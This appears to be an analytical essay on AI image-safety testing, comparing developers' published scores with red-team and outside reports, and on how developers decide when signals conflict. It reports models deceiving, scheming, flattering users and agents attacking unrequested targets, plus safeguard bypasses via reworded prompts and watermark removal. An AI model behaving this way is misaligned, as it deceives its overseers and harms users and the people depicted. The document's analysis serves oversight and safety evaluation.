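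| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Extremism | 1.8% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Self-harm | 6.2% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Erotic | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |

OpenAI describes Sol as "on par" with the June model because none of its differences is statistically significant. For Luna, it reports a minor decline on extremism with low statistical significance. But both new models did worse than the June model in all four categories, and the plain average failure rate rose from 2.2% to 3.9% for Sol and 4.6% for Luna. If Sol were no different, it would still do worse in all four categories about one time in 16, so the results don't prove a decline, but "on par" is generous. A single test across all the categories would have had a better chance of detecting a decline.

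The extremism set probably has fewer than 300 prompts, because a rise from 1.8% to 5.0% would normally be significant with 300 per model, unless OpenAI used an unusually strict threshold. Luna's 7.0% would have been highly significant with 300 prompts, which suggests that the set is smaller still. Even with 300, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.8% only if the new rate were above 6%. "No significant difference" is therefore weak reassurance, and sample sizes or confidence intervals would have made that clear.

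The four categories leave out much of what makes images difficult, such as the unnoticed hazards and private information that CSR-Bench covers. OpenAI's image test also contains only forbidden requests, so it can't show whether a model refuses harmless questions about pictures.

It is also unclear how much the images affect the score. Across the six models that OpenAI compares, the self-harm score with images correlates strongly (0.95) with the self-harm score on OpenAI's general set of difficult conversations. The six models are closely related, so one change in training may have improved both scores, or the models may be reacting mostly to the words. OpenAI could find out by replacing the images with a blank canvas, as Zhang and colleagues did.

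OpenAI released a larger model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports generally better image results than GPT-5.6 Sol's, with a decline in the hate category that is not statistically significant. Sol was a fairly low baseline, since in August it had scored below its predecessor in every image category.

### Human evidence in OpenAI's cards

The vision sections of both cards contain only automated results. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and from adversarial human red teaming. OpenAI also says it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. It does not report how many of these requests and jailbreaks involved images.

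The jailbreak tests in the Astra card are better designed than the image test. Attacking models wrote a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. If Astra had only learned to recognise the attackers it trained against, it should have done worse on that half. OpenAI also gives 95% confidence intervals and warns that earlier models' low scores are to be expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat those models. A second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns, and credits the model with a success only if it withstands every attempt allowed. OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that these attacks used images, but the same design would work for image attacks.

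User reports are another kind of human evidence. For the August update, OpenAI tested its models on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Luna made roughly 30% fewer. The test resembles reusing red-team prompts, since people found the failures and a language model with web access graded the new answers. However, it measures accuracy instead of harmful output, and OpenAI has no separate result for images. A similar set of flagged conversations about pictures would show whether the four image categories match the problems users encounter.

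OpenAI also found a disagreement between an automated test and real use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages that broke policy rose from 3.3% for the June model to 9.9% for the new one, a statistically significant increase. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users. This result is not specific to images either.

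The results from simulated users and from real traffic could both be correct. OpenAI designed the simulated users to be adversarial, and most real users aren't, so a weakness that appears only under pressure might barely affect ordinary traffic. It would still matter to the few people whose conversations resemble the simulations. OpenAI doesn't explain how it identified undesirable responses online, and a method that misses subtle failures would also find no increase. The company released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Its disclosure of both results was at least more candid than reporting only the reassuring one.

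### What the two developers disclose

The table covers the Gemini cards from July 2025 to September 2026 and the vision sections of OpenAI's August and September 2026 cards. "Not disclosed" means that the developer did not publish the information there, though it may have done the test.

| | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Automated image score | Change from an earlier model, with all harms combined | Score for each category, with earlier models for comparison |
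| Human testing with images | Human red teaming reported, but no separate image result | Not disclosed |
| Number of image prompts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed in August |
| Grader checked against people | People reviewed flagged answers; agreement rate and sample not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Stated effect on release | Council used assurance results (July 2025); later models met child-safety thresholds; effect of image score not disclosed | Effect of image score not disclosed |

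## Harms found after release that earlier scores did not show

Once a system is public, journalists, campaigners, regulators and security companies report harmful output. Their reports are a third kind of evidence, which anyone can compare with the developer's published scores. If the reports and scores seem to conflict, the score may have been wrong, the test may have measured something else, or the developer may have changed the product since the test. In the cases of Sora, Grok and ChatGPT, the last two explanations fit better than the first.

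### Sora 2 and false news

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with sound, on September 30, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company collected thousands of adversarial prompts through red teaming and ran them through a version of the model without its usual refusals. It then measured how many of the unsafe videos its safeguards would block. Subtracting the scores from 100% gives these error rates:

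| Category | Unsafe videos not blocked | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual content, without use of a likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Nudity and sexual content, with use of a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Two weeks after the Sora app's release, Rubinson and Chomnalez (*OpenAI’s Sora*, 2025) tested it for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They asked for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread, and Sora made 16 of them (80%), including all five that came from Russian influence operations. It made 11 on the first attempt. When Sora refused, the testers reworded the request up to twice. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts.

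The closest category in OpenAI's table is political persuasion. If Sora had let through only 4.5% of NewsGuard's requests, the chance of 11 or more first-try successes in 20 would be less than one in a billion. So NewsGuard was almost certainly testing a different kind of request from the ones OpenAI had scored. A newsreader at a desk looks the same whether the story is true or false, and OpenAI had already warned in the card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

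For such videos, OpenAI relied partly on watermarks and metadata, and published no score for either. NewsGuard used a free online tool to remove a watermark in about four minutes, leaving only slight blurring. Three Sora videos that supposedly showed police pepper-spraying Antifa protesters got millions of views with the watermark still visible. Sora had refused to illustrate a similar claim about the National Guard in NewsGuard's test, so a refusal in a small test is weak evidence that users can't get such a video.

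The 80% figure rests on only 20 claims, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. NewsGuard also left out six claims about named public officials, whom Sora was supposed to refuse to depict. If Sora had blocked all six, the rate would have been 62%. Still, NewsGuard took the most recent claims from a database, which is much better than picking the ones that seem likely to work.

The safeguards may also have changed around the time of the test. On October 10, NewsGuard used a prompt that produced videos of a man resembling Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The same prompt failed on several accounts on October 15 and 16.

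Other reports concerned harms closer to the ones OpenAI had scored. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, describes misinformation researchers who told The Guardian they could make videos of mass shootings and bomb scares. They called Sora's safeguards effectively "not real". But in OpenAI's own test, the safeguards missed 4.9% of violent videos. At that rate, if someone gets the model to produce 14 such videos, there is about an even chance that at least one gets through. The researchers' success doesn't show that the score was wrong. A video of a bomb scare may also contain no violence for a filter to detect.

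RMIT also mentions a civil rights group's complaint that Sora had no explicit ban on "targeted hate". The group linked this omission to the spread of racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos. Content that a policy allows counts as safe in any score based on that policy.

### Grok and pictures of real people

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out on November 17, 2025. The company sent Grok single messages that broke its safety policy and had another model judge whether Grok helped or refused. Grok answered 7% of them with its reasoning mode on and 5% with it off. When xAI added a jailbreak, the rates were between 0% and 2%. The card's table of malicious-use tests also covers agents and hidden instructions, but it has no row for making or editing pictures.

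Six weeks later, on December 29, an image feature for Grok launched on the social network X, and people used it to undress real people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, studied the next 11 days. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children.

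The 3 million figure is fairly robust. Random sampling adds an error of about 1%, and if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were only 90%, the true share would be 69% rather than 65%. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images. Sampling error alone puts it between about 19,000 and 28,000. If the classifier wrongly put one in 200 of the other images in this category, it would produce about 100 false flags, so the estimate depends heavily on people checking the flags.

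According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine who had consented, so some of the 3 million images may show people who had agreed to them. Even if only a tenth showed real people who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days.

CCDH's 65% and the 5% to 7% in xAI's card measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that xAI's test was wrong by a factor of ten. CCDH measured a share of the images posted, which leaves out refused requests and anything Grok made in private. xAI measured how often a chat model helped with forbidden requests. Its score may have been accurate, but it was not evidence about an image feature that launched six weeks later.

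X limited image generation to paying users on January 9, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app still undressed people in photographs despite X's changes. Two products can use the same AI but have different safeguards, so testing or fixing one gives little evidence about the safety of the other.

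xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) followed in April. The violation rate on plain forbidden requests had fallen to 0.00, and the rates with jailbreaks were at most 0.02. But the table of malicious-use tests still had no row for pictures, so a reader could see a clear improvement in the score and learn nothing about the failure that had made the news.

One reason may be that these cards are for language models. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, describes the model as primarily a text model that accepts images but produces text. That scope is reasonable, but someone worried about edited photographs needs test results for the image product itself.

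### ChatGPT images in June 2026

On June 8, Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* that people had asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to restore a photograph without attaching one, and the chatbots invented unsettling images. These were the first of the disturbing pictures reported in June, and nobody had to attack ChatGPT to get them. Many of the images may not have broken any policy, in which case an automated test would count them as safe, although they are plainly a bad answer to a request for photo restoration.

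Ten days later, the BBC reported a more serious problem, in a story reprinted as Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard, a British AI security startup, had got sexualised and graphically violent images from ChatGPT by slightly altering a widely shared joke prompt. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had got similar results from Grok with a prompt that never explicitly asked for such content. Grok refused when Axios tried the prompt.

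The ChatGPT model was presumably Images 2.0, and OpenAI had reported in April that about 99% of that model's output was safe. One success after an unknown number of attempts is consistent with that score.

A bigger problem is that a prompt filter has little to detect in a prompt that sounds innocent. In April's instant-mode test, the prompt check and the image check together missed 3.9% of the violating pictures, but the image check alone missed 12.7%. If prompts like Mindgard's get past the prompt check, the safeguards could miss violating pictures at about three times the published average rate, and an attacker who found such prompts would keep using them.

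OpenAI responded to the BBC by adding safeguards against this type of prompt. By the next day, the researchers claimed that small wording changes could still produce disturbing images, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). If they were right, rerunning only the original prompt would have made the problem look solved.

OpenAI had also received a related finding before it published the April score. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a way around the safeguards that produced sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard reported it to OpenAI on January 28 and published it on February 19. The April card reported no human findings about sexual images, so readers could not tell from it whether the weakness remained.

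In the September card for Images 2.5, OpenAI said it had studied how harms appear in its products and had moved from checking whether output matched a list of categories towards judging the risk of a harmful outcome. This is a sensible way to catch problems like those reported in June, but OpenAI does not mention those reports in the card or say whether the new test included similar prompts.

### What an incident report says about a failure rate

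Suppose an image generator produces something forbidden once in 10,000 requests of a certain kind, and 1,000 curious people each try 20 such requests. The chance that at least one of them gets a forbidden picture is

$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 86\%$$

If 1,000 people try to get a harmful picture from a system and one succeeds, that person may post it or call a journalist, while the other 999 have nothing to show. If the system failed once in 100 requests, at least one person would almost certainly succeed, and the news story might look the same. An incident report shows that a failure is possible, but without the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the system fails once in 100 requests or once in 10,000.

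Outside testers can report how many attempts they made, as NewsGuard did, but they still choose the prompts. Some also have a commercial interest in the result. Mindgard, for example, works in AI security, so a widely reported weakness in ChatGPT is good publicity for it. Having someone else repeat the test would therefore be useful, but this is difficult when journalists withhold the prompt to prevent misuse and the developer quickly blocks it. Axios could not reproduce Mindgard's result on Grok, possibly because xAI had already fixed the fault, the prompt works only sometimes, or Mindgard's result was unusual.

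CCDH's random sample is much better evidence about frequency than a collection of striking examples, but CCDH could take it only because Grok posted its pictures in public. Most people use ChatGPT in private, so only OpenAI could take a similar sample there.

### Billions of images a week

If 0.1% of the roughly 4 billion images people create with OpenAI's products each week were harmful, that would be 4 million harmful images. Even a rate of 0.001%, which most people would call an excellent safety record, would mean 40,000 a week.

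About 1.9 million sexualised images from Grok appeared each week during the period CCDH studied. At OpenAI's volume, a failure rate of 0.05% would produce as many harmful images. A very low failure rate on a large service's system card can therefore matter as much as a high rate on a smaller service, if the images are equally harmful.

But multiplying all this traffic by Sunburst's adversarial failure rate of 1.09% would give about 44 million forbidden pictures a week, which is almost certainly far too many, since most people just want a birthday card or a logo. A better calculation separates adversarial requests from ordinary ones:

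$$H = N\left[a\,r_a + (1-a)\,r_o\right]$$

Here $H$ is the number of harmful images, $N$ is the total number of requests, and $a$ is the share of requests that are adversarial. The failure rates are $r_a$ for adversarial requests and $r_o$ for ordinary ones. For simplicity, we assume each request produces one image.

The earlier estimate of 4,400 harmful images a week, which assumed that one request in 10,000 is adversarial, covers only the first term. Ordinary requests would add another 4,000 if they fail once in a million, or 40,000 if they fail once in 100,000, which is nine times the number from adversarial requests. An adversarial test measures only $r_a$, so it could miss most of the harmful images. The pictures that Gangwar describes were failures on ordinary requests.

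A developer could estimate $r_o$ from a random sample of real output. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check 300,000 images and find no failures to be confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. An automated grader with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 300 of those, few enough for people to check by hand, along with a sample of the unflagged images.

The adversarial share is also hard to know and can change quickly. Within days of the launch of Grok's image feature, sexualised pictures made up most of what Grok posted on X. Even a safety test that exactly measured Grok's response to each kind of request could not have predicted how many people would make those requests.

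### Three kinds of test on the same applications

Each of these cases compares a developer's test with outside evidence that used different prompts and sometimes a changed product. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme removes some of these differences by testing the same applications in three ways. Its pilot used only text and studied mild failures, so it helps compare the methods but doesn't measure how dangerous image generators are.

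Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a user's dietary needs and give travel advice. In NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing checks claimed capabilities, red teaming puts an application under stress, and field testing examines regular use.

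NIST's model tests used only three scripted prompts about the sitcom *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore and eight about a Fourth of July cookout. Red teamers had to break the applications' guardrails, for example by extracting a spoiler, which stood in for private or dangerous information. Field testers asked about whatever interested them within each task and stopped when they had what they needed.

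Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, report results for one application per task, based on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers and 196 sessions. People labelled all the conversations, so errors by an automated grader can't explain the differences. Each cell below gives the scores for model testing, red teaming and field testing in that order, from 0 (lowest risk) to 10:

| Application | Combined score | Expert labels only | Guardrail violations only |
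|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.72 / 2.88 / 2.36 | 0.72 / 3.52 / 3.06 | 3.00 / 3.87 / 3.42 |
| Television | 2.29 / 3.55 / 4.29 | 2.29 / 3.75 / 3.58 | 5.00 / 5.40 / 3.26 |
| Meals | 6.30 / 3.39 / 2.80 | 6.30 / 3.74 / 3.56 | 5.33 / 4.24 / 2.50 |

On the combined score, each method gave the worst result for one of the applications, so a developer who used only one method would have worried about a different application depending on the method. But some of this disagreement comes from the scoring. The combined scores for red teaming and field testing include the testers' own opinions, while model testing has only expert labels. With expert labels alone, red teaming and field testing nearly agree on all three applications, and only model testing differs.

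Greenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap on the meal planner. Users may have missed problems that experts noticed, the model may do badly on single automated prompts, or the scripted prompts may not resemble real use. The expert labels help separate these explanations. Experts scored the field sessions at 3.56 and users scored them at 2.03, so users do seem to have missed some problems. But the experts' own scores differed more, rising to 6.30 for the scripted sessions. The eight scripted prompts were all about one cookout, so the choice of prompts could easily account for this larger difference. The published scores have no confidence intervals, and NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

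The television task also shows a weakness in user reports. Field testers' answers about whether they had seen spoilers gave a risk score of 0.0, while experts who labelled the field sessions scored guardrail violations at 3.26. The scores aren't directly comparable, because withholding permitted information also counts as a violation. But people who haven't watched a series often can't tell that an answer has spoiled it. Similarly, people who believe a fake news video have no reason to report it.

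*Reality Check*, a 2025 paper on AI evaluation, argues instead that field testing can reveal rare situations that single-prompt benchmarks miss. It recommends observing people over several sessions under partly controlled conditions. This would supply the denominator that incident reports lack, although 19 field testers are far too few to find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. A developer could use the same design for an image generator and have experts check a sample of the pictures that users thought were fine.

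## How developers decide when the signals conflict

NIST could publish three conflicting scores for one meal planner without reconciling them, but a developer with conflicting results has to decide whether to release the product, change it or hold it back. Several developers have published rules for the most dangerous of these decisions, and a few have described particular decisions in enough detail to compare the rules with what happened.

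### What the written rules settle

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. The policies generally set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has to add safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the process in the most detail. Every model it covers first goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests. A score fixed in advance indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" supply further evidence and can include red teaming by human experts, consultations and laboratory studies. The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can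 ask for a deep dive. It then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designated deputy decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

If an automated score and an expert disagree, OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so either can prevail. But the automated tests have an advantage because they run first. If no score reaches its threshold, the advisory group may recommend no further action, and no expert gets the chance to disagree. OpenAI limits this problem by running periodic deep dives to check the automated tests. It also treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use.

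The framework covers far less than the safety scores in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Sexualised deepfakes, gore and fake news reports fall outside these categories, so the framework offers no guidance when red-team findings about them conflict with automated scores.

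The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets closer attention, and one that reaches a critical capability level needs a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. When experts got usable weapons information from Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google decided that the result met the alert threshold but not the critical capability level, so it still had to judge how much weight to give the human evidence.

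Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect since July 2026) relies on risk reports, in which the company assesses its models and explains its decision to proceed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version, Anthropic can signal in a report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve the report if the decision depends partly on how much Anthropic adds to existing risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review, according to Anthropic's record of changes.

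One of these reports shows how a developer can end up relying on human judgement by default. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that they could no longer show its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. Even if all 16 had agreed, as many as 17% of similar colleagues might have disagreed, and all 16 work for the company whose model they were judging. METR (2026), which reviewed the report externally, expected Anthropic to change the public version along the lines discussed in METR's updated review.

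The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a margin for uncertainty, and not to proceed if a model fails them. They also agree to test the modalities relevant to each risk, so a text-only score wouldn't be enough for a risk that arises from images. The code lists benchmarks, red teaming and studies with human participants as examples of suitable methods, but doesn't rank them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices, which are still based on the Preparedness Framework, fit the code and a Californian law.

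None of the four documents appears to rank an expert's finding above an automated score, or the reverse. This is defensible, since a good test can be better than a careless expert. But a developer can then follow its own rules and side with either one when they conflict.

### A bioweapons expert looks at infographics

OpenAI had to make such a choice for Images 2.0 in April 2026. It wrote prompts asking for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biological toxins and other dangerous substances, and had a bioweapons expert check the results. The expert judged a few of the pictures accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI could not have based its decision on the headline score of about 99% safe output, because that score combined every category of harm and a few dangerous infographics would hardly have changed it.

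OpenAI then set its safeguards as if the model had reached the High threshold in biology. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Producing an accurate image falls short of that threshold because the novice must also succeed in the laboratory, but OpenAI acted without waiting for evidence about laboratory success. It wrote a biology policy specifically for images and had its safety model check every input and output against it. It also uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse, and suspends some of the accounts involved.

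In September, the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, stayed below the High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity in automated tests, but OpenAI kept the biology safeguards as a precaution.

That was probably right, because the expert's concern in April was that a picture could help a novice, and the September tests only graded answers to technical questions. A model could score below the threshold and still draw a clear, accurate diagram of something dangerous. OpenAI also advertised Images 2.5 as better at infographics than its predecessor, which if anything makes the April finding more relevant. A second review by the same expert would have tested the concern more directly.

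The precaution also took fairly little extra work, since OpenAI already had similar safeguards for its text models. Much of the burden falls on people with legitimate requests, such as a teacher who wants a diagram of how a toxin works. OpenAI hasn't published how often the biology policy blocks them. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the safeguards have prevented any harm, because they never see the infographics that OpenAI blocks.

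### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

A year earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had good scores and a much vaguer human warning about an update to its chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI later reviewed the case, which concerned text, in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

The automated evaluations looked good, and the small share of users to whom OpenAI had given the new version seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch to see how it behaves, felt that this one was slightly off, mainly in its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

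OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it, and finished the rollout on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28 and later called the release the wrong decision.

Both sets of favourable results could miss sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured it, and the user test measured whether people liked the answers. Since people often like flattery, sycophancy may have raised the user test score. OpenAI also thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the problem, so user approval may have both contributed to the sycophancy and helped hide it.

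After the review, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. This is the closest any of these developers has come to stating which signal prevails, but it doesn't specify how worried testers must be before OpenAI blocks a launch.

Hindsight may also make the testers look more reliable than they were. If they feel uneasy about every third update and most of those turn out fine, their unease is weak evidence. OpenAI could check this against its records of earlier launches. But even weak evidence would have justified a few more days of testing the model's tone, especially since the old version was still working.

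### A warning about an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even for use inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that Apollo had tested this version and found that it schemed and deceived at very high rates in situations where deception would help it reach a goal.

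This case is also about text. It is hard to classify as human or automated testing because Apollo's researchers wrote the scenarios and interpreted how the model behaved in them.

Anthropic did not release that version. Its own tests had shown similar behaviour, and it strengthened its countermeasures before releasing a later version that May. It attributed most of what Apollo had seen to the fact that the early version followed harmful instructions from whoever had set it up far too readily. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue some goal at any cost. Anthropic added that the model often remarked that a scenario seemed fictional, and that its attempts at sabotage would probably have failed.

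Those are good reasons to expect a repaired model to behave better, but not to skip repeating the test. The system card has no Apollo result for the released version, so readers have to rely on Anthropic's own tests to know whether the repair worked. In general, testing an early version gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, but it also means the testers' advice is about a model that no customer will use.

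### Repair, and who has to prove what

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

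A day leaves little time to look for variations on an attack, and OpenAI's June 2026 fix for violent pictures in ChatGPT seems to have missed some. Researchers claimed the next day that small changes in wording still worked. The UK AI Security Institute is better placed to find such variations. Its testers had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse weekly since May 2025, with access to non-public tools, so they could regularly attack the repairs as well. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with such bodies as voluntary, so presumably neither CAISI nor AISI can hold up a release.

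OpenAI's largest published repair came before a release and did not involve images. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Internal evaluations and expert assessments both contributed to that conclusion. Critical is the level above High, and OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

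OpenAI had another reason to worry after a swarm of its agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened and red-teamed the systems in which it trains them. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also required the strictest security for all work on Astra, and much of that work remained paused until it met the new standard.

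OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI released the model that month with stronger safeguards. Because it had acted when it could not yet rule out that Astra met the threshold, it had a 25-day head start on safeguards that turned out to be necessary.

The new arrangements also include a rule for conflicting signals. Automated monitors check the models in training for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and similar behaviour. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

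OpenAI has at least stated who has to prove what and by when, whereas Google published no such standard of proof for its manual reviews of image scores that had worsened. OpenAI's rule applies to training rather than to release, and monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A developer could easily adopt a similar rule for release, with a deadline of days instead of minutes.

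### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced a broader restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment.

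Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The argument for slowing down is that the size of the risk depends on what developers do. For example, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them.

The pause fits what Anthropic had learned in October, when its automated attacker, Anvil, got past its filters more successfully than human testers did. If that result contributed to the pause, the two sets of findings did not conflict, because human testers and Anvil had both found ways through. Anvil's results added evidence that the holes were more serious than the bug bounties had suggested.

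It is too early to know how the pause will turn out. Much depends on how Anthropic decides that the filters are good enough. Its improved protection for hidden reasoning looked excellent against a fixed set of attacks but modest against Anvil, which is closer to a determined attacker. If Anthropic judges its filters by a fixed set of attacks, it could resume releases soon, perhaps too soon. It would do well to choose the measure before it sees the results.

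### Why precaution is more common than a veto

A developer can respond to a severe finding by blocking the release, adding safeguards as a precaution, deciding after review that the finding doesn't matter much, or repairing the fault and testing again. Developers rarely blocked a release in these cases. Apollo's advice came closest to stopping one over a single finding, and Anthropic released a repaired version soon afterwards. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued that models were beginning to approach developers' own risk thresholds, and that developers therefore had to learn to refuse releases. Anthropic's pause is the clearest example since then, but it applies to all its new frontier models rather than to one that failed a test.

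OpenAI's rules similarly say that its advisory group should try to recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This tends to favor adding a filter over cancelling a launch, since a filter is nearly always less disruptive.

There is a sound argument for this preference. Let $p$ be the probability that a finding reflects a real danger, $L$ the loss if the developer ignores a real danger, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. If the response fully prevents the loss, it is worthwhile when

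$$p > \frac{C}{C + L}$$

Suppose an expert warns that an image generator could help a novice make a weapon, and the generator then passes an automated test. Before either result, the developer thought there was a 10% chance that the generator was dangerous. The expert warns about 80% of dangerous models and 20% of acceptable ones. The test passes 40% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones. If the expert and the test make unrelated mistakes, the probability of danger after both results is about 16%.

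If the loss is 100 times the cost of an unnecessary filter, the developer should add the filter whenever the probability of the loss is above 1%. If cancelling the release would cost 50 times as much as the filter, cancelling is worthwhile only above 33%. Evidence that puts the probability between 1% and 33% therefore justifies adding the filter but not cancelling the release. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the thresholds will usually be large.

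With these numbers, passing the test is also far from enough to justify removing the filter. The test would have to pass no more than about 2% of dangerous models for the probability of danger to fall below 1% despite the expert's warning. This reasoning supports OpenAI's decision to keep the biology safeguards for Images 2.5. The developer would need a very sensitive test, or a new expert opinion, before dropping a low-burden safeguard against a terrible outcome.

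The argument assumes that the filter works. If it stops only half of the dangerous pictures, half of the expected loss remains, and the developer has to reconsider whether to cancel the release. A developer that responds to every severe finding by adding another filter avoids that decision and will never cancel a release, however weak the filters are.

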